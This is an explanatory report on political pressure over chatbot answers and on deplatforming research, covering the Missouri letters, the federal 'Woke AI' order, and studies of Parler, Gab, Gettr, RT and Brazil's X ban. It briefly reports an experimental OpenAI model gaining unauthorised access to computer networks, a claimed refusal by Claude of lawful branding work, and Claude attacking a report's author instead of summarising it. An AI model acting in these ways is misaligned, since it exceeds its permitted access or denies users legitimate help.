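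Two legal scholars told Platformer that the ruling protects the chatbot companies. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that Bailey's power to enforce consumer law doesn't let him threaten an investigation "to pressure private companies into changing how their products speak about" Trump. Evelyn Douek of Stanford found the fraud claim so ridiculous that "calling a lawyer is almost a mistake".

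Bailey's best reply is that he asked for information and did not tell Microsoft to change any answer. *Vullo* doesn't prevent an attorney general from investigating real deception, so the dispute depends on whether consumer protection was Bailey's true purpose. A court would have good reason to suspect that it was not, because in the letter he cites no deceptive advertisement, threatens the loss of immunity and complains about how chatbots ranked one politician.

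Missouri had taken the opposite position in *Murthy v. Missouri*, when it sued the federal government because Biden administration officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they hadn't shown the kind of injury needed to sue. In its letter to Microsoft, Bailey's office described that lawsuit as a fight against censorship. It is hard to see why officials may pressure companies over rankings of presidents if it is wrong to do so over posts about vaccines.

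Douek pointed out that a strong legal defence matters little if companies have political reasons to appease officials. She also thought winning in court was often not the main aim of such letters, because they can turn up embarrassing internal emails. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or didn't respond.

There appears to have been no lawsuit or published finding since. Catherine Hanaway has replaced Bailey as attorney general. In August 2026 Missouri joined 14 other states in a letter to OpenAI on a different subject. The states complained that an experimental OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to several computer networks, and accused the company of failing to control it (State attorneys general, 2026). Nobody seems to have asked chatbots MRC's question often enough before and after July 2025 to show whether Bailey's letters changed any of their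 answers.

### Pressure from Washington

Republicans in Congress first worried that the government had made AI companies censor too much. In March 2025, Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 companies for their communications with the Biden administration. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* and Platformer both called these requests subpoenas, which are legally binding. But the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* says Jordan sent letters, and MLex's *US House Judiciary seeks documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025) also says he "wrote to" the companies.

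The confusion may come from a separate investigation. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025) records that Jordan did subpoena eight technology companies in February 2025 about their dealings with foreign governments. The committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) reports that by March 2026 those subpoenas covered ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, and had produced thousands of documents. Neither inquiry began with a provoked refusal. Jordan sent his letters to the 16 AI companies to investigate jawboning, although a powerful committee's demand for years of documents also pressures the companies that receive it.

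The clearest link between published chatbot failures and national policy is the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Examples in its opening section include an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the pope and the Founding Fathers, and another that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. The order doesn't name Google, but the first example closely matches the Gemini pictures that users had posted as a game 17 months earlier. Trump might have issued a similar order without those pictures, but they helped him justify this one.

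The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Because this rule is about intent, a refusal that training produced by accident would not obviously break it. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026.

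The order has a stronger legal basis than Missouri's letters because the government is acting as a customer, and customers can choose what they buy. The order doesn't directly restrict what a company sells to anyone else, but a developer that wants federal contracts may find it easier to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government.

Individual members of Congress have also cited other kinds of failure as evidence of bias. In November 2025 the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google about defamatory statements from its Gemma model. Google had called them hallucinations, meaning falsehoods that a model makes up, and had removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. Blackburn (2025) replied that the statements were "emblematic of a broader pattern of bias". Defamation is a serious fault whichever party the victim belongs to, but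 it is evidence of bias only if the model defames one side more than the other.

### When a company's limits look ideological

The Heartland Institute is a free-market think tank in Chicago, best known, according to PBS's *In Shift, Key Climate Denialist Group Heartland Institute Pivots to Policy*, for promoting the idea that climate science is open to debate. In June 2026, Heartland writer Kendal reported in *Claude shows the future* that Claude had declined a colleague's request for help with branding. He argued that the refusal was a sign of a much larger danger, that AI companies could tilt markets and politics by denying their tools to lawful groups with unpopular views.

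Kendal described one refused request, and Heartland kept its access to Claude. His account doesn't include a full log, the name of the model, a repeat of the test or a reply from Anthropic. In an unrelated article, The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company trains Claude "to treat different political viewpoints equally" and tests for bias before every launch. Neither Kendal's account nor the spokesperson's statement is enough to establish what happened, but a paired test with an environmental group in Heartland's place would help.

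Kendal's broader argument doesn't depend on this example. If a few AI models become essential to ordinary work, a company that refused to serve its political opponents would have great power over them. But one declined task is much less serious, especially when other chatbots are available.

Critics of Israel have made a similar accusation against the same chatbot. Cook (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI confesses it’s been trained to protect Israel*, writes that John Menadue, a former Australian diplomat, asked Claude to summarise a United Nations report on media coverage of Gaza, and that Claude attacked the report's author instead. If so, Menadue had good reason to complain, but the "confession" in the title adds very little to his complaint. Cook himself warns that it is an illusion to think chatbots are "being honest" when they criticise themselves.

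Anthropic's conflict with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was over military use of its models, not a refused prompt. Fortune (2026) reported that the company objected to language that would let the Pentagon use the models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Conway Daily Sun described the dispute as a refusal to remove built-in safeguards against those uses. Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Claude, and in March 2026 his administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, after which Anthropic sued.

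The two sides described the dispute differently. For Anthropic, it was about two dangerous uses of AI. Blaze Media's *Trump fired Anthropic for being 'leftwing nut jobs'* (2026) quotes Trump calling the company "leftwing nut jobs". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in June that his department had kicked Anthropic out "forever" and that "every passing day" proved it right, according to QOSHE's *Hegseth, White House allies intensify attacks on Anthropic* (2026). The limits weren't partisan on their face, since people of any party can worry about mass surveillance. But a private company was deciding what an elected government could do with a product it had bought, and someone can object to that without believing that Claude is biased.

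The conflict also shows that officials can call a safety measure ideological without any screenshot or provocation. Developers who eliminated every mistaken refusal would still face this kind of accusation over limits they set on purpose.

### Pressuring the referee or holding firms to account

Platformer compared the Missouri letters to "working the refs", in which a coach disputes every call so that the referee will hesitate over the next one. Missouri's choice of recipients is good evidence for this reading. Bailey wrote to the company whose chatbot had refused to rank anyone, but not to xAI, although Grok had been calling itself "MechaHitler" around the same time. An official worried mainly about chatbots and antisemitism would presumably have written to xAI first.

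Platformer argues that such pressure has worked before. It notes that Meta stopped fact-checking political speech after politicians complained, that X restored the accounts of banned right-wing activists, and that YouTube stopped removing false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election. The sequence suggests, but doesn't prove, that complaints caused all three changes. Musk had bought X in the meantime and had his own reasons to restore the accounts.

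The critics also have a serious case. Most tests find that leading chatbots lean left on American politics, and the companies hold the records that could explain why. Some of the chatbot answers MRC flagged are plain errors that any user would want fixed. According to Fox News, MRC reported that in January 2026 ChatGPT denied that anyone named Charlie Kirk had been assassinated, months after the conservative activist was killed. Google told Fox that Gemini is designed to give neutral responses, but no one can verify that from a statement alone.

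MRC Free Speech America also cites a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, in which five chatbots rated 26 think tanks. The average objectivity score was 3.4 out of 5 for centre-left think tanks and 1.8 for right-leaning ones. The institute had a stake in the result because it was one of the think tanks rated. The gap also doesn't show which ratings were wrong. But if journalists and donors rely on such ratings, the think tanks have a legitimate interest in knowing where they come from.

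Letters from attorneys general are also a normal way to question powerful companies. Montana's attorney general wrote to Google about Gemini in February 2024, citing the state's consumer-protection and human-rights laws (Montana Attorney General, 2024). In August 2025 a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders*, 2025). By June 2026 a coalition of states was investigating OpenAI on a wide range of topics, and the company was reportedly cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). It would be odd to consider all this legitimate oversight but consider a question about political bias intimidation simply because of its subject.

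Political pressure may have produced some useful evidence. Anthropic released its paired test of political bias while defending itself against the charge, covered by 404 Media, that its AI is "woke". The timing doesn't prove that the criticism prompted the release, but the release lets the public check more than it could before.

Both readings can be true of the same campaign, or even the same letter. What the official asks for matters most. A request for test results or written policies helps the public find out whether a chatbot is biased, even if the person asking hopes to embarrass the company. A threat over one unflattering answer gives the company a reason to produce a more flattering one, whether or not it is more accurate. Missouri's letter contained both. An attorney general who wanted only information could have sent the question about unequal treatment to every major developer,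 including xAI, and published the replies.

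## Where people and attention go after a ban

Aggrieved users can easily leave for another service without an official's help. The fourth premise of the argument is that they move to less guarded systems and become more extreme there. Nearly all the evidence about such moves comes from social media research on deplatforming, the removal of a person, group or service from an online platform. Some studies found that bans send people to fringe sites, while others found that banned people lose a large part of their audience. The studies mostly measured different things, so their findings conflict less than they appear to.

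Migration can refer to users, activity or attention. Users can open accounts on a new site but hardly use them, so little activity moves with them. A banned commentator can also post every day on a new site to almost nobody, which moves the commentator's activity but not the audience's attention.

People can also join a new site without leaving the old one. Wei and Yang (2025), in *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites*, therefore measure "non-use" (using the old service less) separately from "new use" (using another one more).

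### The shutdown of Parler

The clearest evidence that activity moves comes from Parler, a social network popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right, which had about 2.3 million daily users. Amazon stopped hosting the site on 11 January 2021, five days after Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol. Parler came back online with another host on 25 February.

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used browsing records from 112,705 Americans whom the research company Nielsen pays to let it track their computers or phones. These records include reading without posting, which counts of posts miss. The researchers selected people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020. They matched these Parler users with people of similar background and habits who had spent that long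 on other fringe sites, such as Gab, Rumble or Telegram, but not on Parler. After matching, 996 people remained, 344 of them Parler users.

The comparison matters because interest in fringe sites was rising anyway that January. The researchers subtracted the comparison group's change from the Parler users' change, a method called difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the shutdown, and their activity had indeed moved in parallel beforehand. The estimates below are for the chance that a Parler user visited a site on a given day:

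| Sites | Change on desktop | Change on phones |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |

The researchers found no significant change in how often these people visited fringe social media, counting Parler and the other sites together. With groups this small, they could have missed a moderate change in either direction, but they found no sign that the shutdown reduced the activity it targeted.

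Horta Ribeiro and colleagues caution that the result concerns an entire platform at a time of unrest. Parler's users had also already chosen a fringe site, so they wanted what such sites offer and knew where to find it. A ban on one account doesn't affect other people's accounts, so most of that person's readers have much less reason to move to another site.

### Banned accounts on Gettr

Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, studied individuals instead. They collected about 15 million posts from the first ten months of Gettr, a close copy of Twitter that opened in July 2021. Among Gettr's verified accounts, 454 belonged to people or organisations suspended from Twitter, and 1,588 to ones still on Twitter. The two groups posted similar material on Gettr and shared an audience there, so the comparison is fair.

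Gettr replaced Twitter for people who had been banned, while people who still had Twitter accounts used Gettr as a secondary site. On an average day, 53 percent of the banned accounts were active on Gettr. Among people with accounts on both sites, 10 percent were active on Gettr and 69 percent on Twitter.

The same difference appeared in January 2022, after Twitter suspended the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene. The podcaster Joe Rogan denounced the suspension and opened a Gettr account on 2 January, and many of his listeners and her supporters followed. Rogan quit ten days later, after criticising Gettr's policies. Half of the ordinary accounts that joined that month went idle within 68 days, whereas it took 216 days for half of those that joined at Gettr's launch to do so. Many earlier users left too, but banned users who had joined at the launch didn't leave any faster than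 before. Meanwhile, people with accounts on both sites didn't noticeably reduce their use of Twitter.

These figures don't measure what share of banned people move. Mekacher and colleagues started from accounts that were already on Gettr, so anyone who gave up social media after a ban, or chose Telegram, is missing. The 53 percent figure covers only people who had moved and gotten verified.

### Trump's ban and the users who stayed

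A ban on a famous person can also affect users who have lost nothing themselves. Twitter banned Donald Trump, who had 88 million followers, on 8 January 2021. Wei and Yang tracked the desktop browsing of 12,400 American Twitter users from 1 January to 18 February, leaving out 6 and 7 January because the Capitol attack made those days so unusual. They used an interrupted time series, which checks whether behaviour jumps or changes direction when an event occurs.

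Twitter use didn't change immediately after the ban, but its rising trend turned into a slight decline. Visits to 28 alternative sites, including Gab, BitChute and Breitbart, immediately rose by about 6 percent and then tapered off. People who started using these sites generally didn't cut back on Twitter.

The average hides a difference between right-leaning and left-leaning readers. Daily use of alternative social media rose by about 9 percentage points among readers of strongly right-leaning news, and by about 12 among those who read the most of it. Left-leaning readers showed no comparable rise, and the heavier readers among them visited Twitter more. Right-leaning readers also visited alternative news sites such as The Epoch Times less often. Wei and Yang suspect that this was because Twitter had removed many accounts that spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced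 the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) examined that removal of 70,000 accounts and found the effect its title describes.

The effects of Trump's ban are hard to separate from those of other events that month. Wei and Yang had only five days of data from before the ban, and Parler went offline three days after it, which sent people to some of the same sites. As a check, they repeated the analysis for YouTube, which banned Trump five days after Twitter did and where he had far fewer followers. Most of the effects weakened or vanished, as they should if Twitter's ban had caused them. But the slight downward turn in Twitter use appeared again, so something other than the ban may explain it.

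Growth on the fringe sites themselves looked much larger than 6 percent. *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* (Buntain, Innes and colleagues, 2023) found that posts on Gab's public timeline rose from about 58,000 a day in the month before the Capitol attack to 129,000 in the month after, then fell to 74,000 by April. Twitter and Reddit users also shared more links to Gab, and more people searched for it on Google. Buntain and colleagues don't claim that the bans caused this, since politics and news coverage changed at the same time. But Gab was so much smaller than Twitter that a tiny share of Twitter's users could have doubled its activity.

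Some people who moved explained why to the followers they were leaving. Buntain and colleagues quote a Facebook post about survival equipment that recommended the video site Rumble as YouTube without the "shadow banning, deplatforming and politically correct nonsense". Discussion of censorship by technology companies also increased on Gab for several weeks after the bans. Complaints about bans can evidently serve as advertising for a rival site, even among people whose interests aren't mainly political.

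### What happens to the banned person's audience

People who move to a fringe site after a ban can lose much of their audience, even if the site is crowded. Britain First, a British far-right group, had 1.8 million followers on Facebook before the company removed it in March 2018. According to research that Buntain and colleagues cite, it then had about 12,000 on Gab, less than 1 percent as many, though other followers may have gone to Telegram. Another study they cite tracked more than 10,000 channels that YouTube had removed and found that the creators who reopened on BitChute reached a much smaller audience overall, although some far-right commentators rebuilt theirs.

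The broadest evidence comes from *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024), which covers 165 bans of 101 influencers by YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter between 2016 and 2021. The influencers ranged from politicians to internet personalities, and many had ties to fringe movements. The researchers measured Google searches for each person and visits to the person's Wikipedia page, because these can reflect interest wherever it starts. They compared each influencer with others who were banned later, so everyone in the comparison was controversial enough to lose an account eventually.

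Attention jumped in the month of the ban and then declined. A year later, the bans had reduced Google searches by an estimated 63 percent (95 percent confidence interval 46 to 75) and Wikipedia visits by 43 percent (24 to 57). The size of the loss is uncertain, but both intervals exclude zero.

Platforms usually ban people after a scandal, which could distort estimates of how much a ban reduces attention. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a scandal tends to attract attention, so the ban's true effect is probably larger than their estimate. That is reasonable for most cases, but not for an influencer whose fans had turned away in disgust, because they would have lost interest even without a ban.

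A more serious problem is that searches and page views may miss loyal followers. Someone who already subscribes to a commentator's Telegram channel doesn't need to look the commentator up. The study is therefore better evidence about the curious public than about the core of a movement.

The best-known influencers lost proportionally more attention than the rest, and people banned for misinformation lost more than people banned for other reasons. The effects of temporary and permanent bans didn't differ detectably, and the researchers recommend that platforms consider temporary ones. But the comparison is very imprecise. The Google data are compatible with temporary bans leaving people anywhere from about half as much attention as permanent bans to more than twice as much.

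### Why fringe sites can grow while audiences shrink

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the one for Parler because of the difference between deliberate and coincidental attention. Parler's users had sought out the site, whereas many people on Twitter or YouTube come across an influencer while looking at something else and won't follow that influencer to a site they have never opened. This is a conjecture, but it fits the other studies well.

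Suppose 100,000 people a day see a commentator's posts on a large platform, and 5,000 of them are devoted followers. The platform bans the commentator, and 4,000 of the devoted followers (80 percent) move to a fringe site that had 8,000 daily users, which increases the site's users by half. The commentator may well be posting more than ever, but their daily audience has shrunk by 96 percent, from 100,000 to 4,000.

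In this example, someone who studied only the fringe site would conclude that the ban had backfired, while someone who counted only the audience would call it a success. The ban worked if it was meant to keep casual users from coming across the commentator, but it failed if it was meant to break up the core following.

### The EU's ban on Russian state media

Governments sometimes order bans too, and people in countries without the ban can serve as a comparison group. On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from television, websites and social media. Anyone who wanted pro-Russian material could still look for it elsewhere, so researchers can use the ban to test whether other suppliers step in.

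Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026), in *Censorship in Democracy*, analysed 677,780 tweets about the war from 146,633 users in five EU countries, Britain and Switzerland. Twitter users in Britain and Switzerland could still see both outlets during the two weeks after the ban that the study covers. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled each tweet as pro-Russia, neutral or anti-Russia.

Compared with users outside the EU, EU users posted 13.6 percent fewer pro-Russia tweets after the ban. Their total number of tweets about the war fell by only about 7 percent, so they had partly changed what they posted, not just posted less. Among EU users who had interacted with RT or Sputnik, or with somebody who had, the ban reduced pro-Russia tweets by 21.7 percent, or roughly one tweet every nine days.

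Other sources of pro-Russia content didn't fill the gap left by the ban on RT and Sputnik. The EU users who seemed most likely to replace the outlets had posted pro-Russia tweets on at least four of the eight days before the ban, but their pro-Russia output fell by 14.5 percent and their tweets didn't attract more engagement. Very few people had ever cited the two outlets directly, so the loss of those citations can't explain the overall fall. Caesmann and colleagues think RT and Sputnik had given other users stories to repeat. In support of this, the share of EU users' tweets that covered the outlets' five main topics of the day fell by 17 percent compared with users outside the EU.

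The study covers one platform for two weeks, so it would miss anyone who moved to Telegram. Without French users, the estimated effect on users close to the outlets is less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. British and Swiss users also mentioned the outlets about a third more often after the ban. If RT and Sputnik had shifted their efforts to those countries, some of the difference could come from a rise there. But the share of pro-Russia tweets outside the EU barely changed, which suggests that most of the difference came from a fall within the EU.

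The researchers also tested whether the ban reduced trust in the EU. In 2025 they surveyed 900 people in Germany, France and Italy and told half of them about the ban. That half rated the EU's commitment to free speech and independent media 0.09 standard deviations lower than the others did. The result is significant only at the 10 percent level, so it is suggestive at best. The drop was concentrated among people who called themselves centrists, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. If the finding holds up, a ban can reduce trust in a government among people who had no grievance beforehand.

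### Brazil's ban on X

Most of the people who left X when Brazil banned it were not the aggrieved ones. The country's Supreme Court had ordered X to remove accounts that it held responsible for spreading misinformation after supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed government buildings in January 2023. X refused, and later wouldn't name a legal representative in Brazil. On 30 August 2024 the court banned the platform, which had about 40 million Brazilian users. The ban lasted 39 days.

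People in Brazil could still reach X through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, but they risked a fine of about $9,000 a day. AP's *Brazilians turn to new digital outlets after ban of Musk's X* (2024) reported that most users turned to Bluesky and Meta's Threads, neither of which is a fringe site like Gab. *A Blue Start* (2025), a study of Bluesky's network, records a spike in new accounts at the time of the ban.

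Some posting on X continued during the ban, though. In *Após queda no volume de postagens*, the Brazilian research group FGV Comunicação Rio counted an average of 616,000 posts a day about Brazilian politics in the month before the ban and 140,000 in its first week. The average was 482,000 in the month after the ban, and it recovered further when major political events followed.

In *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans*, Ventura, Barrie and colleagues (2026) examined who kept posting during a ban. They estimated the politics of 7,471 politically engaged users from the news sites those users had shared, and collected about 6.7 million of their tweets from June to December. After adjusting for how much each side had posted in June, they found that right-leaning users posted 5.8 times as much as left-leaning users during the ban.

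Ventura and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. One is that people could show respect for the court by staying away, or defiance and loyalty to their side by getting round the ban. The other is that once many people on one side have left, the site becomes less useful to allies who remain. The researchers call this a ratchet, because the change didn't fully reverse when the ban ended. Nine percent of the users never came back, and an online summary of the paper, also titled *The partisan effects of social media bans*, adds that these were disproportionately left-leaning. It reports that the share of likes going to right-leaning users rose from about 73 percent before the ban to 90 percent during it, then settled at around 80 percent.

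The ban may not account for all of this, since the two sides had begun to diverge in mid-August as the legal conflict escalated. The 9 percent could also be too low, because the researchers couldn't collect tweets from about 18 percent of the users they had selected, some of whom had deleted their accounts. They didn't track where people went. In an earlier presentation, *Echo Chambers After the Ban* (2025), they listed migration as a topic for future research.

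After Twitter banned Trump in 2021, the Americans who took up new sites were mostly on the right and objected to the ban. In Brazil, by contrast, left-leaning users were more likely to leave X, apparently because they accepted the court's decision. Their departure made X more conservative there without any influx of conservatives.

### What a ban offers someone who wants one

The result on attention is the most relevant to someone who hopes to be banned, because it tracks particular people. Growth at Gab or Gettr helps the owners of those sites, some of whom advertise them as "censorship-free", as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note. It does little for a banned commentator unless the new users came to hear that commentator.

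On average, a ban seems to leave a provocateur worse off. A year after their bans, the influencers received far less attention than they otherwise would have. This was true even though the bans had already brought the kind of publicity that a provocateur wants, since the researchers found their cases through news shared on Reddit.

The trade-off may look better to someone with a short-term aim, such as a candidate in the last week of a campaign or a director with a film to promote, because attention did rise in the month of the ban. It may also look better to someone who lives on donations, since a few thousand loyal followers can be worth more than a large audience that never pays.

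The least famous people may have the most to gain from a ban. In the study, influencers with smaller audiences lost proportionally less. An unknown activist has almost no audience to lose, and a ban might bring their first national coverage. The study can't show how often this happens, because it left out people whose search figures were too low to measure reliably.

It also doesn't separate people who wanted a ban from people who dreaded one. Someone who expects to lose an account can collect followers' email addresses and open accounts elsewhere in advance, so they may keep more followers than the average influencer did.

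A provocateur can also aim for a penalty short of a lasting ban. The AfD's Beatrix von Storch lost access to her Twitter account for only 12 hours, and her party made an advertisement about it. Afterwards she could still tell the story to the same followers.

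## Whether bans make people more extreme

Radicalisation is a shift towards more extreme views, speech or ties, and it is much harder to measure than a move between sites. Someone who loses a Twitter account for racist jokes and posts the same jokes on Gab has moved without changing their views. Several studies found that people wrote more hateful or abusive posts after a ban, while others found little change or a change that soon faded. None of these studies shows that resentment of the ban caused any change.

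### What researchers measure

People disagree about what counts as extreme. The political scientist Tamar Mitts told Wang (2025), in *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem*, that governments and technology companies often mean views far from the majority's, a definition that could cover any unpopular minority. More often, she said, governments tie the word to calls for physical harm. *Subdued but Unbroken* (Zhong and Zhang, 2025) defines extremism as beliefs and actions that reject democratic norms and pursue their goals by radical or coercive means. Researchers can rarely survey people's beliefs both before and after a ban, so they look for signs of extremism in their posts.

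Many studies use Google's Perspective tool to score a post's toxicity, or how abusive it is, from 0 to 1. Ali, Saeed and colleagues note in *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (2021) that adding a full stop inside the word "moron" can cut a sentence's score from 0.93 to 0.12. Toxicity is also closer to rudeness than to extremism, so a polite argument for expelling a minority could score lower than an angry complaint about a parking fine.

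Measuring hate speech comes closer to measuring radicalisation, but it can miss coded language and count posts as hateful because of their topic. Mitts (2021), in *Banned*, trained software to recognise several kinds of hateful post. The words that best predicted anti-Asian posts included "virus" and "pandemic", and those for white supremacy included "#maga" and "#trump2020". An ordinary Trump supporter's post about the election could therefore raise the white supremacy score.

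Some researchers count how often people mention extremist groups' accounts, but a mention can be an insult, so the count shows contact rather than approval. Others measure a group's cohesion by how much its members share one another's posts and slogans. But a group can be close-knit without becoming more extreme, and it can lose most of its members while the rest turn violent. Still others score the political lean of the news that people share, which leaves out anyone who never posts links.

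### Suspended users on Gab

Mitts compared users of the same fringe site, Gab. She found 30,444 who had Twitter accounts under the same name, and tracked whether Twitter suspended them between September 2020 and February 2021. Twitter suspended 2,200, of whom 745 posted on Gab during the study. Mitts matched each of them with an unsuspended user whose Gab posts had been about as hateful. She then scored both groups' posts on a 0-to-10 index covering hatred of various groups and support for white supremacy.

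| Period after suspension | Extra rise in hate score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0.28 | ±0.58 |
| First 7 days | 0.44 | ±0.37 |
| First 30 days | 0.45 | ±0.33 |
| First 90 days | 0.30 | ±0.32 |

The middle column shows how much more the average score rose for suspended users than for their matches. At 30 days, the difference is about 17 percent of the suspended users' earlier average of 2.62. This effect is probably real but could be anywhere from small to substantial, and by 90 days it is no longer clearly distinguishable from zero.

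Mitts and the political scientist Jack Snyder reported a much larger figure in a later article, which measured hate speech with keywords instead of the index. Suspended users posted more than three times as much hate speech on Gab as before, while the amount didn't change for similar users who kept their Twitter accounts. Suspended users also mentioned hate groups' accounts more often.

The tripling is in the number of posts on one site, so it doesn't mean that these people became three times as hateful. Someone who wrote ten hateful posts a week on Twitter and ten on Gab, and now writes all twenty on Gab, doubles the count there without writing more than before. The 17 percent rise in the average score is a better guide to whether the posts changed. Redirected tweets are unlikely to explain that rise, since tweets scored far lower on the index than Gab posts.

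### Moving from Twitter and Reddit to Gab

Many people open a Gab account only after losing one elsewhere. Ali and colleagues searched 29 million Gab posts from 2016 to 2018 for users whose names matched those of suspended Twitter or Reddit accounts. They used software that was right 94.5 percent of the time to judge whether the same person ran both accounts. The matches that remained were 3,074 people from Twitter and 5,216 from Reddit.

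On Gab these people posted more often than before, though to far fewer followers. Former Reddit users became more toxic. Among former Twitter users, about 60 percent were slightly less toxic on Gab and 20 percent were much more toxic. According to the study's summary, suspended users became more toxic, which is true of the Reddit group but not of most former Twitter users.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show what these people would have written if they hadn't been suspended. It compares their posts on one site before the ban with their posts on another site afterwards, when the rules, the other users and the year were all different. Ali and colleagues also didn't know why the accounts were suspended, and a person banned for fraudulent links may react differently from one banned for racial abuse. People who keep their old username are probably more eager than most to win back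 their followers.

### People who kept their accounts

Bans might also radicalise people who only see them happen. On 10 August 2018, Twitter removed 133 accounts linked to the Proud Boys, a far-right American group with a record of street violence. Zhong and Zhang analysed over 12 million tweets by 9,728 followers of those accounts, from a year before the ban to a year after. They compared the followers' behaviour after the ban with a prediction based on weekly figures from before it.

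Followers retweeted one another much less than predicted. They retweeted outsiders more, most often about Trump, patriotism and the failings of the media. The group's hashtags made up a smaller share of those they used. The share of their output that contained hateful language, the group's slogans or links to right-wing news sites did not change significantly. Zhong and Zhang conclude that the ban left overall cohesion largely intact.

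That conclusion seems too confident. Retweets between followers, the most direct sign of cohesion in the study, fell sharply. The study didn't detect a change in slogans or hateful language, but this doesn't show that none occurred. The number of tweets with the group's slogans, for instance, could have fallen by as much as 64 percent or risen by as much as 11 percent.

The study also leaves out 16,289 followers whose accounts were private or were later suspended by Twitter. The suspended followers were probably among the most extreme. The group's founder resigned that November, and several members faced prosecution over a violent clash in October, so the ban wasn't the only pressure on the group.

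The bans after the Capitol attack affected a much wider public. In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) studied Twitter users they had surveyed about their politics during the 2020 election. They scored the news that 762 of these users shared each day from January 2020 to the end of 2021. They paired each one with a Reddit user who had shared similar news in 2020, because Reddit users lived through the same events without a comparable wave of bans.

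Immediately after the bans, the Twitter users shared more extreme news. The shift was about the size of the difference between the Washington Post and the more left-wing HuffPost. Liberals and conservatives also moved further apart. Buntain and Snegovaya estimate that extremity returned to its pre-ban level within a few weeks and then kept falling. The Reddit users became less extreme immediately and showed no clear trend afterwards.

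Buntain and Snegovaya warn against reading these results as explicitly causal. Their sample includes only people who were still active on Twitter when last checked in April 2022, and conservatives were more likely to have dropped out by then. Anyone angry enough to leave Twitter for good is missing. The results also seem sensitive to the method. *Individual-Level Moderating and Differential Effects of Deplatforming* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same survey, reported that most groups became more moderate and only "very conservative" users became more extreme.

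### People who were already changing

There are four main explanations for why posts get worse after a ban, and only one involves a grievance. The simplest is selection. Platforms ban people for what they post, so a ban may come when someone is already becoming more extreme and their posts would have got worse anyway.

Mitts checked for this and found no sign that suspended users were becoming more hateful than their matches before the suspension. She argues that the exact day of a suspension is fairly arbitrary, because Twitter kept changing its rules and often left violations up for months. That argument is less convincing for the two large waves of suspensions in her data, one after Twitter's campaign against the QAnon conspiracy theory and one after the Capitol attack. Hate speech rose across Gab after the attack. Mitts gave the unsuspended users random dates in place of a suspension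 date. Unless those dates clustered in the same weeks as the suspensions, some of the difference between the groups may reflect what was in the news.

Selection can also make a community look more extreme even when none of its members has changed. Suppose a forum has 900 casual members and 100 committed ones, and 5 percent of the casual members' posts are hateful, compared with 40 percent of the committed members' posts. If everyone posts equally often, 8.5 percent of the forum's posts are hateful. If 90 casual and 80 committed members move to a new site after a ban and keep posting as before, 21 percent of the posts there are hateful.

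Something like this may have happened at Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, after a campaign to take it offline. According to research that Zhong and Zhang cite, many casual users left, the core stayed active and more toxic newcomers arrived. To rule out this kind of selection, researchers have to follow the same people from one site to the other. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), a study of the Reddit rival Voat, instead tracked talk about migration, which it acknowledges can't establish what individuals did.

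### Looser rules

A person may also have held the same views all along and been careful about expressing them on Twitter. Among the earlier studies that *No Easy Way Out* (2023) lists, those that found less toxicity after a ban mostly looked at the platform that imposed it, while those that found more mostly looked at the sites people moved to. This is what one would expect if people adjust their language to each site's rules.

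Mitts told Wang that extremist groups deliberately put milder material on large platforms to reach the public and organise on smaller ones with weaker enforcement.

Voat provides the clearest example among ordinary users. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) followed members of two banned Reddit communities to Voat: the QAnon forum GreatAwakening and FatPeopleHate, which mocked overweight people. The toxic share of a typical member's messages rose from about 20 percent on Reddit to almost 40 percent on Voat. The rise began as soon as people arrived, and it also occurred among members who kept using Reddit.

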